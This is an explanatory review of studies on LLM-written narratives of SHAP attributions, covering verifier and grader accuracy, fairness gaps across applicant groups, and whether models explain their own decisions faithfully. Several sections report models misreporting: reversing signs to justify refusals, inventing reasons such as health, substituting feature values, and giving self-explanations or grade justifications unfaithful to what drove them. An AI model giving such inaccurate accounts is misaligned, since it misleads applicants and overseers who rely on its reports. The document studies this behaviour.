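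DeepSeek-R1 was almost useless as a verifier. When it checked gpt-oss's texts, it accepted 200 of the 209 faulty ones, and it rejected sound texts nearly as often as faulty ones (3.1% and 4.3%). Its overall accuracy was still 76.3%, but accepting every text would have given 77.8%. Overall accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a verifier, especially when most of the texts are sound.

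The natural errors were also harder to detect than the inserted ones. DeepSeek-R1 caught 12 of the 30 inserted errors but only 9 of the 209 that gpt-oss made. Qwen3 caught every inserted error but missed 13% of gpt-oss's natural ones.

These results don't show much about whether a verifier can catch reversed signs. The SHAP explanations, for a model that predicts income, give each feature's importance across the whole dataset. These global importances have no sign, so any direction in the text is an error, and the sample verifier prompt includes an instruction to check for this. Spotting that a text gives a direction is easier than checking whether the direction is right. The other two tabular cases also use global importances, so none of the three resembles the loan example, in which the verifier would have to compare "helps slightly" with +0.010.

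Mermigkis and colleagues then sent 65 faulty texts through the revision loop, with up to ten rounds each. They did not use DeepSeek-R1 as a verifier, and in each of the four remaining pairs, the verifier eventually accepted at least 63 of the texts. As in correction loops based on extraction, acceptance doesn't prove that the explainer fixed the error, since even the best verifier accepts 13% of faulty texts on a single reading.

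### High marks without any attributions

A verdict can be checked against human labels, but broader ratings of quality are harder to interpret. In *From XAI to Stories*, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The writer received SHAP or LIME attributions for some explanations, but for others it received only the forecast, the feature values and the forecasting model's usual errors.

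The grading method, G-Eval, weights each possible mark *i* by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i)$$

A judge that gives 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3 returns 4.3. For the machine-learning forecasters, the average scores were:

| Attributions given to the writer | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
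|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts is statistically significant, and it is small.

The rubric explains the accuracy result, because it tells the judge to assess only the information that the writer received and not to penalize anything missing. A writer without attributions can get full marks by correctly repeating last week's consumption and the average error. The accuracy score therefore does not measure faithfulness to an attribution table, even though the study defines it as faithfulness to the SHAP or LIME values.

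The lay score is more worrying. Under its rubric, the judge assesses whether the explanation helps a non-technical user understand why the model made the prediction. Writers without attributions could only guess the reason from the feature values and general knowledge, but their explanations scored as well as the others. This is an example of explanations being plausible without being faithful.

Even with a table to check against, a five-point rubric is open to interpretation. A 3 for accuracy means "some factual errors" with the main message intact, while a 2 means multiple errors that misrepresent the information. The loan narrative correctly gives loan length as the main reason for refusal but misstates a balance, reverses a sign and swaps two ranks, so a judge could reasonably give it either mark.

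### What a rubric score can be trusted for

Rubric grading's strength is its flexibility. A grader can use a rubric to check whether the tone suits an applicant who has just been refused a loan, whether a suggested reason is presented as fact, and whether the explanation contains invented features or omissions. Extraction can't assess tone, and it needs extra rules to check anything else besides rank, sign or value.

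Extraction is better when someone needs to find and fix the error, because a low score can be traced to a particular entry. An accuracy grade of 0 doesn't show where the error is. The grader can be asked to justify the grade, but the reason it gives may not be what determined the grade. Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025), in *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, tested graders that highlight errors in a text and then score it. They altered the highlighted errors and checked whether the score changed accordingly. Several popular language-model graders didn't consistently give faithful explanations of their own scores.

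Mermigkis and colleagues report accuracy only for the verifier's decision to accept or reject, so a verifier could get credit for rejecting a faulty text for the wrong reason. This matters in a revision loop because the explainer tries to fix whatever the verifier's justification mentions.

Another concern is that language models prefer text from their own family. *From XAI to Stories* used DeepSeek-R1 as both a writer and a judge, and its explanations got the highest average score, 4.66, ahead of GPT-4o with 4.29 and Llama 3 8B with 3.90. The other judge, GPT-4, is closely related to GPT-4o. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces the effect of each judge's bias but doesn't remove it. On accuracy, which depends less on taste, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored almost the same (4.71 and 4.73).

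Extractors have less opportunity for such favouritism because they don't judge the text's quality. Unlike an extractor, a grader is also given the attribution table, so it might treat a vague sentence as agreeing with the table when a person without the table would find the sentence unclear.

Agreement with human ratings is the usual evidence that a grader works. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the output of five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. The model rated them from the viewpoints of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. Its ratings had a fairly strong rank correlation with human ratings (0.693), though the researchers don't treat the model as a direct substitute for people.

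Human opinion is a sensible standard for clarity but a much less sensible one for faithfulness, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave. For example, a grader that agreed perfectly with the lay raters in Feustel and colleagues' study would share their preference for answers that experts judged less correct. The 50 labelled narratives from Zytek and colleagues are a better kind of standard for accuracy because the labels depend on specific errors rather than a general impression.

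The two approaches can work together. Extraction could check ranks, signs and values, while a rubric covers tone, invented content and unsupported reasons. If the extractor finds no errors but the grader rejects the text, a person could look at that case first.

### Whether well-rated explanations help with decisions

A narrative can be accurate, clear and pleasant to read without helping anyone. *Quality Without Usefulness* examined this, using the same electricity data as *From XAI to Stories*, by the same researchers, and the type of narrative that had done well in that study. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one narrative for each of 60 weekly forecasts. The five experiments had no human participants. The same two models made all 2,730 judgments, under prompts that described them as having limited knowledge of machine learning.

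| Task | Judgments | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 720 | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with some narratives from the wrong week | 600 | 45.0% | 47.9% (right week), 45.8% (wrong week) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if three inputs changed | 360 | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 330 | 36.4% | 40.5% |
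| Decide whether a forecast is reliable | 720 | 95.0% for normal inputs, 30.0% for manipulated ones | 98.3% for normal inputs, 15.0% for manipulated ones |

The narratives made no statistically significant difference in the first four experiments, but they may still have had an effect. The results of the first experiment are compatible with a narrative cutting the odds of a correct answer by half or raising them by nearly half.

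Unreadable answers also affect that comparison, because they count as wrong. 38 of the 240 answers with a narrative were unreadable, as were 13 of the 120 without one. Among the readable answers, the judges were right 46.5% of the time with a narrative and 46.7% without.

In the second experiment, some judges received a narrative about a different week as a placebo. Such a narrative would score very badly on rank, sign and value accuracy, yet the judges did about as well with it as with the correct one. They also had the feature values, the SHAP values and the model's usual error, so they may not have needed the narrative. The task is therefore a poor test of whether faithful narratives are more useful than unfaithful ones.

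The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the placebo. The researchers conclude that adding text raises confidence regardless of its content. However, the increase for the placebo just missed statistical significance, which weakens this conclusion. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and error figures didn't significantly raise confidence either.

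It is unclear whether people would respond in the same way. The researchers suspect that narratives would mislead people more, because fluent text tends to persuade them. But people may also gain more from narratives, since a language model can easily read a list of SHAP values and most lay readers can't. The stories of Martens and colleagues helped people more than SHAP plots did, but that experiment measured whether people understood the explanation, not whether they could tell when to distrust a prediction.

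The fifth experiment tested this and produced the only significant effect on accuracy. The researchers changed the household's consumption in previous weeks to extreme levels, very low in the cold season and very high in the warm season, and recomputed the forecasts and SHAP values. The judges had to notice that the inputs were abnormal. They did so in 30% of cases without a narrative and 15% with one. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 55% to 29%, while GPT-4o almost never noticed in either condition.

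Part of this may be a general tendency to answer "reliable" after reading an explanation, since the judges also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts. But the narratives also gave them little reason for doubt because, according to the researchers, they faithfully described the new attributions and presented them as if they made sense.

Neither an extractor nor a grader that compared such a narrative with its table would find anything wrong, because the problem is in the inputs. The researchers recommend showing readers a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

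## Comparing accuracy across social groups and current models

A bank that scores its narratives for rank, sign and value will usually look at the average, which doesn't show whether most of the errors fall on particular kinds of applicant. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, published in November 2026 by Wannes Van den Bulck, Sofie Goethals and David Martens of the University of Antwerp, compares the accuracy of narratives written for women and men, younger and older people, and several other groups. It also reports some of the most recent accuracy scores for language models that explain attribution tables.

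### Four datasets and three versions of each prompt

The researchers trained a random forest on each of four datasets and selected 100 people from each who had received an adverse decision.

| Dataset | Prediction | Adverse decision | Cutoff | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | bad credit risk | loan refused | 25% | sex, age, foreign-worker status |
| Saudi employees | leaving the company | promotion denied | 40% | gender, age, health problems |
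| Portuguese school students | failing the final year | compulsory remedial classes | 10% | sex, age, health |
| American law students | failing the bar exam | admission refused | 50% | gender, race |

The last three decisions are hypothetical. The researchers set the cutoffs low enough to get enough adverse cases, which matters later for the students.

The random forests did not use the characteristics in the last column, called protected attributes, so these have no SHAP values. A generator might still respond to them, so the researchers generated narratives for each person from three versions of the prompt. One version disclosed the protected attributes, another withheld them, and the third changed one of them (from woman to man, for example) and left everything else the same.

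All versions gave the generator the person's other feature values, the typical values among accepted people, the predicted probability, the cutoff, and the three features with the largest attributions. The generator had 250 words to explain the decision and suggest what the person should do next.

The EU's AI Act classes lending, employment and education as high-risk fields. Article 86 of the act gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article formally applies already, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems in these fields to 2 December 2027. The right has no practical effect until then, as the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained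 when the postponement was still a proposal.

### Scores by model

The extractor was Grok 4.20, from an outside company, xAI. Six of the 100 extractions that the researchers checked by hand had errors: three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of top features and one missed probability. One wrong sign in about 300 is far too few to explain the differences between the generators, which produced these scores when the protected attributes were disclosed:

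| Generator | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy in the worst and best dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 97.7%, 99.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 91.7%, 98.0% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0%, 97.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8%, 92.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5%, 89.2% |

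All five models copy numbers easily, but they differ widely on sign. Claude gets about one sign in 70 wrong, while GPT-4o-mini gets more than one in four wrong. For the weaker models, the choice of dataset matters almost as much as the choice of model. Ministral's sign accuracy is 93% on the law students but 68% on the loan applicants.

A narrative that puts its three features in the wrong order scores 0.33 or 0 on rank. If all of Claude's rank errors were reorderings, its rank score of 92.4% would mean that about 8 to 11 narratives in 100 had the wrong order. Across all five models, 82% of rank errors were reorderings. In most of the other errors, a small model had moved a less important feature into the top three.

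The newer version of Mistral Large also misreported a larger share of the signs, about 10% compared with fewer than 2% for an earlier version in 2024. It's unlikely that the model got worse at this. The prompts differ, and half of the 2024 cases had a favourable outcome, whereas every case here is a refusal or its equivalent.

The more expensive models are generally more accurate, and Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that poorer institutions will give people less accurate explanations. Price alone is unlikely to stop these institutions from using an accurate model. Claude, the most expensive of the five, cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, so a 250-word narrative from a prompt of up to 4,000 tokens costs less than one cent. Privacy is a better reason to choose a small model, because a bank can run one on its own computers without sending its applicants'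 data elsewhere.

### Plausible falsehoods

In the most common kind of error, which the researchers call a plausible falsehood, the narrative makes a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attribution table. Usually, it presents a feature that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. This accounts for 86% of all sign errors.

That share would mean little if nearly all the features had been favourable, but the published error rates imply that only about two in five were. Random misreadings would therefore have produced this kind of error about 40% of the time.

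The two small models presented 51% to 59% of favourable features as reasons for the adverse decision, slightly worse than a coin toss, compared with 3% for Claude. Blaming every feature without reading the table would get about 60% of all the signs right, so GPT-4o-mini's 71% is only about 11 points above that baseline.

German Credit has the lowest average sign accuracy because several of its feature values sound bad but count in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account, no known savings, or a "critical" credit history. These three values account for 43% of the dataset's sign errors. GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, and even Claude and GPT-4.1 did so in only 80% to 94% of cases.

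The "critical" category also shows that a generator can help an applicant make sense of a surprising sign without inventing a reason. In one narrative, Claude told an applicant that this credit history had worked in their favour and that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same one. Claude could cite that share because the prompt included figures for accepted borrowers.

In the 2024 test with flipped tables, generators often replaced an absurd sign with a sensible one. They did the same here with real tables. The researchers read the faulty narratives and identified two causes. Sometimes the generator's expectations about a feature override the table, and sometimes it distorts the facts to justify the decision.

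The second cause would also fit phi-2's credit narrative, which listed a high income among the reasons for a high risk. But the evidence comes from reading narratives, all of which explain adverse decisions. For these decisions, a generator that tends to justify the outcome would make the same errors as one that is too negative. Testing approved applicants would help to separate these explanations, because a generator that justifies decisions should then present unfavourable features as strengths.

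### Work experience and the gap between women and men

Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted chance of leaving, so it counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which is a sensible general belief but wrong for the model that made the predictions.

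GPT-4o-mini gave the correct sign for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. The error does not depend on gender itself, but 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men.

By a rough calculation, the experience error alone could produce a gap of 25 percentage points, compared with the real gap of 33. This assumes that the generator gets the sign wrong for 95% of people with one to five years of experience, that experience is their most important feature, and that the generator makes no other mistakes. Accuracy would then be about 50% for women and 75% for men.

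The same thing happened with age, since 69% of employees aged 21 to 30 had one to five years of experience, against 16% of the older ones. Here the swapped prompts let the researchers separate the effect of the label from that of the rest of the profile:

| Comparison | Correct sign for the top feature |
|---|---|
| Younger employees and older employees, true ages disclosed | 34% and 67% |
| The same younger employees, labelled younger and labelled older | 34% and 32% |
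| Younger employees labelled older, and employees who really are older | 31% and 68% |

(The last row uses a slightly different set of people, because the researchers matched the two sides on their other protected attributes.)

Changing the label made almost no difference to the gap, which stayed as large when both sides had the same label. The gap must therefore come from something else in the profiles, and the experience error is the obvious candidate.

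The evidence from withholding the protected attributes is less clear. None of the 19 statistically significant accuracy gaps reported is a gap in sign accuracy between groups of Saudi employees when the attributes were withheld, but that gap may have narrowly missed significance. Disclosure did have some effect on another model, Ministral, whose sign accuracy for younger employees was 81% with the attributes withheld and 69% with them disclosed.

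Some other gaps persisted without the labels. In German Credit, GPT-4o-mini tends to name the checking account as the main reason, whatever its actual rank. With age withheld, the model's rank accuracy was 64% for applicants aged 30 and over and 86% for younger ones. Among the Saudi employees, the younger group fared worse instead. Which group gets less accurate explanations depends on who has the feature values that the generator gets wrong.

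The tendency to put the checking account first also affected results for women when their protected attributes were disclosed. The account was the top feature for 38% of women and 57% of men, and GPT-4o-mini named the right top feature for 65% of women and 90% of men. The researchers write that the model puts the account first regardless of its actual rank, but that can't be literally true, because its accuracy would then have been 38% and 57%.

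### Students with nothing against them

For a third of the students, all three top features pushed towards passing. This is compatible with the adverse decision because SHAP measures attributions from the average prediction, while the decision depends on the cutoff, which for students was only 10%. If the average predicted risk of failing were 20%, a student with a risk of 12% could have only favourable features and still be sent to remedial classes. A faithful narrative would include both the fact that the main factors all helped and the fact that the school's cutoff is very low.

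Explanations from Ministral and Mistral Large often found fault with the student instead. Those for students who had never failed a class included the claim that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". A teacher would have taken this for an ordinary explanation, and only checking it against the feature values would have revealed the error.

Students in poor health were in this situation more often than students in good health (44% against 25%), so their narratives contained more of these errors. When the prompt omitted health, so that the label could not affect the narratives, Mistral Large's sign accuracy was 83% for students in poor health and 92% for the others, and Ministral's was 56% and 75%.

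GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the feature value itself. In the Saudi data, it replaced an employee's value with the most common value among accepted employees and built an explanation around it. It wrote that employees who had received outside job offers "have had limited external offers", which "might suggest a lack of confidence" in their current role. The prompt listed the typical values beside the employee's own, which may have made them easier to confuse.

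GPT-4o-mini substituted values more often when the protected attributes were withheld (20 of 38 cases) than when they were disclosed (6 of 38). Withholding them also lowered its value accuracy for women from 95.6% to 84.2%. Nobody has explained why a missing line about gender, age or health should have this effect, but a lender can't assume that removing such lines is harmless.

### How an average conceals the gaps

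GPT-4o-mini's sign accuracy is 64.0% for all the Saudi employees, but 56.3% for the 53 women in the sample and 72.7% for the 47 men. A report that gave only the overall figure would not show this difference.

The overall figure also depends on who is in the sample, which the researchers balanced across groups as far as they could. In a company where 20% of employees were women, the same generator with the same error rates would average 69.4%. The average would be higher only because fewer of the explanations would be for women, the group for whom the generator is least accurate.

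Averaging over features also hides part of the gap between women and men, which is 16 points when all three signs count equally and 34 points for the most important feature alone. Weighting signs by magnitude would make the score better reflect that the narrative these women receive usually reverses the sign of the most important feature.

Splitting the scores by group would reveal these gaps, but an auditor who did only that might wrongly conclude that the generator reacts to gender. Splitting them by feature value is more informative because it shows that the generator reverses the effect of one to five years of experience. It also works when a lender has no record of its applicants' gender or race.

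None of the 19 gaps involved Claude or GPT-4.1, but these two models made so few errors that a gap would have been hard to detect. On the student data, for instance, Claude's sign accuracy of 97.7% corresponds to about seven wrong signs across 100 people. A small gap could still exist, and the remaining errors could follow the same pattern, since both models also had some trouble with the credit values that sound bad.

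### Coverage and the group label

All five models nearly always mentioned the top three features, with coverage ranging from 94.3% for Ministral to 99.9% for Claude and GPT-4.1.

The label itself had more effect on what else the text included, even for Claude. When the prompt included race and gender, Claude told 38% of non-white law applicants and 12% of white ones that neither had played a role in the decision. The share for non-white applicants fell to 10% when the researchers relabelled them as white.

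The assurance is true, but it takes up space in a 250-word text. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed their race and gender, and 28.0% when it didn't. The law data has only three such features, so the difference is less than half a feature per narrative.

GPT-4o-mini's mentions of health were more harmful. It brought up health for 28% of students in poor health and 2% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model didn't use health. Rank, sign and value accuracy don't detect this false reason or other invented factors.

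The disclosed label also changed the tone of some narratives. One of the two most expensive models, with the protected attributes withheld, was the only setup without a significant difference of any kind between groups.

### Reliability of the findings

The work-experience result is convincing because the researchers found the sentences that caused it, and the results from the swapped prompts support that explanation. Others among the 19 gaps are less certain. In the text, the researchers attribute them all to plausible falsehoods, but in their own list they give the cause of six as "unclear". They also corrected for multiple tests separately within each of several hundred small groups of comparisons, so some of the findings are probably due to chance.

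Thirteen of the 19 gaps come from the Saudi data and none from the law data, and GPT-4o-mini accounts for 11. The gaps show that unequal accuracy can arise from errors that don't depend on group membership, but the study can't establish how common this is in practice.

Van den Bulck and colleagues used one prompt template, wrote in English and generated each narrative once. With only three features, the generators had fewer chances to make mistakes than with four or eight. No applicants read the narratives, so it is unknown whether the errors would have changed what anyone believed or did.

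The models are not the strongest of late 2026 either, although the researchers generated the narratives on 29 and 30 October that year. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The researchers used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their paper's grammar and numbers. No published study seems to have tested the newest models on SHAP tables in this way. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small models suggests that the newest models would make few sign errors, but this is a guess.

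### Correct reasons and useful advice

Higher accuracy would not show that a narrative's advice is good. The Claude narrative about the "critical" credit history scored 100% on value, sign and rank. It also included the claim that the applicant's most effective step would be to ask for a much shorter loan, closer to 18 months than 48. The attribution table can't support that kind of claim, and none of the three scores tests it.

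Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested newer models on a related problem. Twenty language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained denials made by fixed rules, such as those for public housing and student aid in the United States. Because the rules are explicit, a program can work out exactly whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. The study did not use feature attributions, so its results are not rank or sign scores.

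In one example, a family applying for public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets were too high, which is true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the housing authority would still turn it down because of the home.

An explanation passes Arunkumar's test if changing the facts it cites, but not the request, could lead to approval. When several rules each justify the denial, citing one is enough only if that rule shares a fact with each of the others. This almost never happened in six of the seven rule systems.

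Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a denial with multiple reasons, 37% still failed. For Gemma 3 12B, 79% did. The correctness of the stated reasons barely helped predict which explanations would pass. A language model asked to judge correctness accepted nearly all of them, but a strong model asked whether acting on the explanation would work could distinguish those that passed from those that failed.

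The five most capable models passed on 92% to 99% of denials with multiple reasons. Some still struggled with four or more independent reasons. But their prompts contained the complete rules, so they could check each one. Without those rules, a generator that receives only a SHAP table and a profile can't determine whether an 18-month loan would have been approved, no matter how capable it is.

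## Explanations a language model gives of its own decisions

In every case so far, the language model explained a decision that something else had made, such as a random forest or a set of written rules. But people also ask language models to make decisions themselves. A bank could put an applicant's details in a prompt and ask the model for a decision and its reasons. The model then has no attribution table, because none exists until a researcher computes one from the model's behaviour.

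A narrator with the table in its prompt only has to copy it correctly. A model's explanation of its own decision can contradict the table for other reasons. Suppose the explanation is that two years in a job helped the applicant, but the computed attribution is +0.010 towards refusal. The model may have no access to what influenced its decision. The attribution may be inaccurate, or it may compare the applicant with the average borrower while the explanation compares them with an unemployed one. The model may also have interpreted the question as being about loans in general.

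Researchers have compared language models' explanations of their own decisions with feature attributions since at least 2023, when *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* by Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT. Later work extends the comparison to tables of financial and medical data.

### Computing SHAP values for a language model

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, gave four small open models from 2024 three financial tasks, without any training examples:

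| Task | Cases | Outcome to predict | Share with that outcome | Numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 7,027 Polish companies | bankrupt within a year | 3.9% | 20 |
| Loan repayment | 79,206 loan applications | fully repaid | 80.3% | 12 |
| Licence expiration | 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong | licence not renewed within a month | 2.1% | 15 |

SHAP needs a number to divide among the features, and free text doesn't provide one. AlMarri and colleagues therefore listed each case's features in a prompt and told the model to return only a probability.

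To estimate the attributions, they started with a typical case and replaced its values one at a time, in random order, with those of the case they wanted to explain, asking the model for a new probability after each replacement. They averaged the changes in probability over four random orders and five typical cases. The loan data has 21 features, including the non-numerical ones, and they calculated that each applicant would need 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 queries. They explained 250 cases for each model and task, for a total of about 1.3 million queries.

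Four orders are very few for 21 features, so the estimates are noisy. Some of the half-replaced cases are unrealistic, such as a borrower with the worst credit grade and the lowest interest rate. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that other typical cases or more queries might change the attributions, but did not test this.

Querying a language model with many combinations of features is getting faster, at least for some models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied a new type of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Querying such a model with 512 combinations took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per input.

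### Stated directions and the model's own SHAP values

In a separate prompt, AlMarri and colleagues described the task, named one feature and asked the models whether that feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. In a second version, they also asked for a brief rationale. Neither version included a particular case or any of the model's own predictions.

The answers are about features in general, so the researchers also needed a general direction from SHAP. For each feature, they correlated its values with its attributions across the 250 cases. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral. In the loan example, years in job would count as negative for refusal, although this applicant's attribution for that feature is positive.

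The table shows how many stated directions matched, first without a rationale and then with one:

| Model | Bankruptcy (of 20) | Loan repayment (of 12) | Licence expiration (of 15) | Average of the three rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10, 13 | 8, 8 | 5, 6 | 50.0%, 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7, 6 | 5, 7 | 9, 8 | 45.6%, 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 7, 4 | 3, 7 | 4, 5 | 28.9%, 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3, 6 | 4, 3 | 4, 5 | 25.0%, 29.4% |

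Qwen and Mistral did about as well as guessing at random among the three answers, which would give 33%. Mistakes were common even for the three most important features.

When the models were asked for a rationale, the total number of matches rose from 69 to 78 out of 188, but agreement fell in four of the 12 combinations of model and task. The improvement was therefore not very consistent, although AlMarri and colleagues call it "moderate, yet consistent". Llama's total stayed at 21 of 47, and its average rose only because the average gives each task equal weight.

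They suspect that the models judged features by their names, treating "profit" as good and "liabilities" as bad. One remedy they propose is to replace the names with neutral labels. But a model without training examples also needs the names to make its predictions, so neutral labels would change its decisions as well as its explanations.

The wording of the question may also have contributed to the mistakes. It asks about a feature's impact "on the classification task", not on the model's own answer, and a "positive" impact could simply mean that the feature is useful. In both of the mistakes shown in the paper, the model answered "positive" for a feature with a strongly negative effect. Counting how often each model gave each answer would help show whether it had misunderstood the question.

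The scoring also ignores magnitude, so a tiny effect can count as a clear direction. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same loan data, reports average attributions for ten features. Qwen's ranged from 0.000 to 0.025. It would be sensible to call most of these "neutral", but the scoring marks that answer wrong whenever the correlation is outside the narrow middle band.

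### Agreement with LightGBM

AlMarri and colleagues also compared the language models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a conventional model made of many decision trees and trained on past cases. Averaged over the four language models, the results were:

| Task | Kendall's tau for the feature rankings | Features with the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.04 | 55.0% |
| Loan repayment | 0.15 | 60.4% |
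| Licence expiration | −0.19 | 58.3% |

The rankings are almost unrelated, and the directions agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. The language models evidently make these decisions differently from LightGBM, but this does not show whether they describe their own reasons correctly.

The interest rate on a loan shows why the two comparisons need to stay separate. In the earlier loan study by AlMarri and colleagues, a higher rate lowered all three language models' estimates that the borrower would repay. It raised LightGBM's estimate, perhaps because other features already accounted for the risk. If a language model said "a high interest rate counts against repayment", it would be describing its own estimates correctly but not LightGBM's.

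In the same study, explanations from all three language models described a high debt-to-income ratio as making repayment less likely. The attributions for two of the models agreed, but Gemma's suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of the chance of repayment.

When a language model explains another model's decision, the other model's attributions are the right standard for checking the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* includes such a task, in which the language model ranks the features behind a credit model's decision without seeing the credit model's own ranking.

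### Rankings from leaving features out

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested rank instead of direction. They gave nine language models prediction tasks from 15 datasets and asked each model to rank all the features by importance. Then they removed one feature at a time from every row and measured the loss in performance:

$$\Delta_j = \text{Perf}(D) - \text{Perf}(D \text{ without feature } j)$$

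*D* is the dataset and Perf is a measure such as accuracy. The feature with the largest loss ranks first, and Spearman's coefficient compares this ranking with the stated one. These are the results for Adult Income, a dataset with 14 features in which the task is to predict whether a person has a high income:

| Model | Spread of the losses (standard deviation) | Share of features named | Spearman (p-value) |
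|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.25 (0.38) |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 (0.41) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.02 (0.96) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | −0.05 (0.89) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.11 | 0.44 | −0.17 (0.67) |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.11 | 1.00 | −0.34 (0.24) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.73 | −0.54 (0.08) |
| Gemma 1B | 0.17 | 0.00 | undefined |

The ninth model, Gemma 4B, had the highest correlation (0.55, p = 0.10). None of the correlations on this dataset is statistically significant.

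Li and colleagues read Mistral's −0.54 as evidence that the features in its self-report differ from the ones that drive its predictions. But the spread of its accuracy losses is only 0.01, so removing any one feature had almost the same effect. The ranking based on those losses may be mostly noise, in which case no self-report could match it reliably.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of influence. Suppose removing years in job changes a model's decision for 20 of 100 applicants, correcting ten mistakes and causing ten new ones. Accuracy stays the same, so the feature ranks near the bottom even though it affected a fifth of the decisions. Leaving out one feature at a time also underestimates features that duplicate each other. Adult Income records education both as a qualification and as a number, so a model that loses one can still use the other.

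Gemma 1B named no features, so its correlation is undefined, as value accuracy is for a narrative with no numbers. Leaving it out of an average would hide the failure, and counting it as zero would treat it like a random ranking. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the share of features that each model named.

On Monk1, an artificial dataset with six features, Mistral has a correlation of 1.000, which the paper marks as significant. But the p-values imply that Mistral ranked only three of the six features, and a random order of three would match perfectly one time in six.

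The most revealing comparison is with a third ranking, which orders features by how strongly they are associated with the correct answer in the data. On a diabetes dataset, GPT-4.1-mini's stated ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with these associations but −0.10 with the losses from leaving features out. It seems to have described what predicts diabetes rather than what influenced its own predictions. Li and colleagues treat this as unfaithful, but their prompt asked which features matter "for predicting the target variable", and GPT-4.1-mini answered that question well.

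### Reports scored against known weights

One way around the uncertainty about attributions is to train a model to use weights that the researchers have chosen. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes. An option's score was the weighted sum of its attributes:

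$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i a_i$$

Here *w* is the weight and *a* is the attribute's value on a common scale. The models were trained on 50 choices per decision-maker and were not given the weights. The weights were random, so common sense could not predict, for example, whether Macbeth would prefer low or high ceilings.

The researchers then estimated the weights that each model was actually using from a new set of choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlations were:

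| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and assigned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports from the original models and the trained models' weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models could report weights that nobody had told them, though not very accurately. Training them to report the weights of half the decision-makers made their reports on the other half more accurate. The training also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best comparable result for people is about 0.80.

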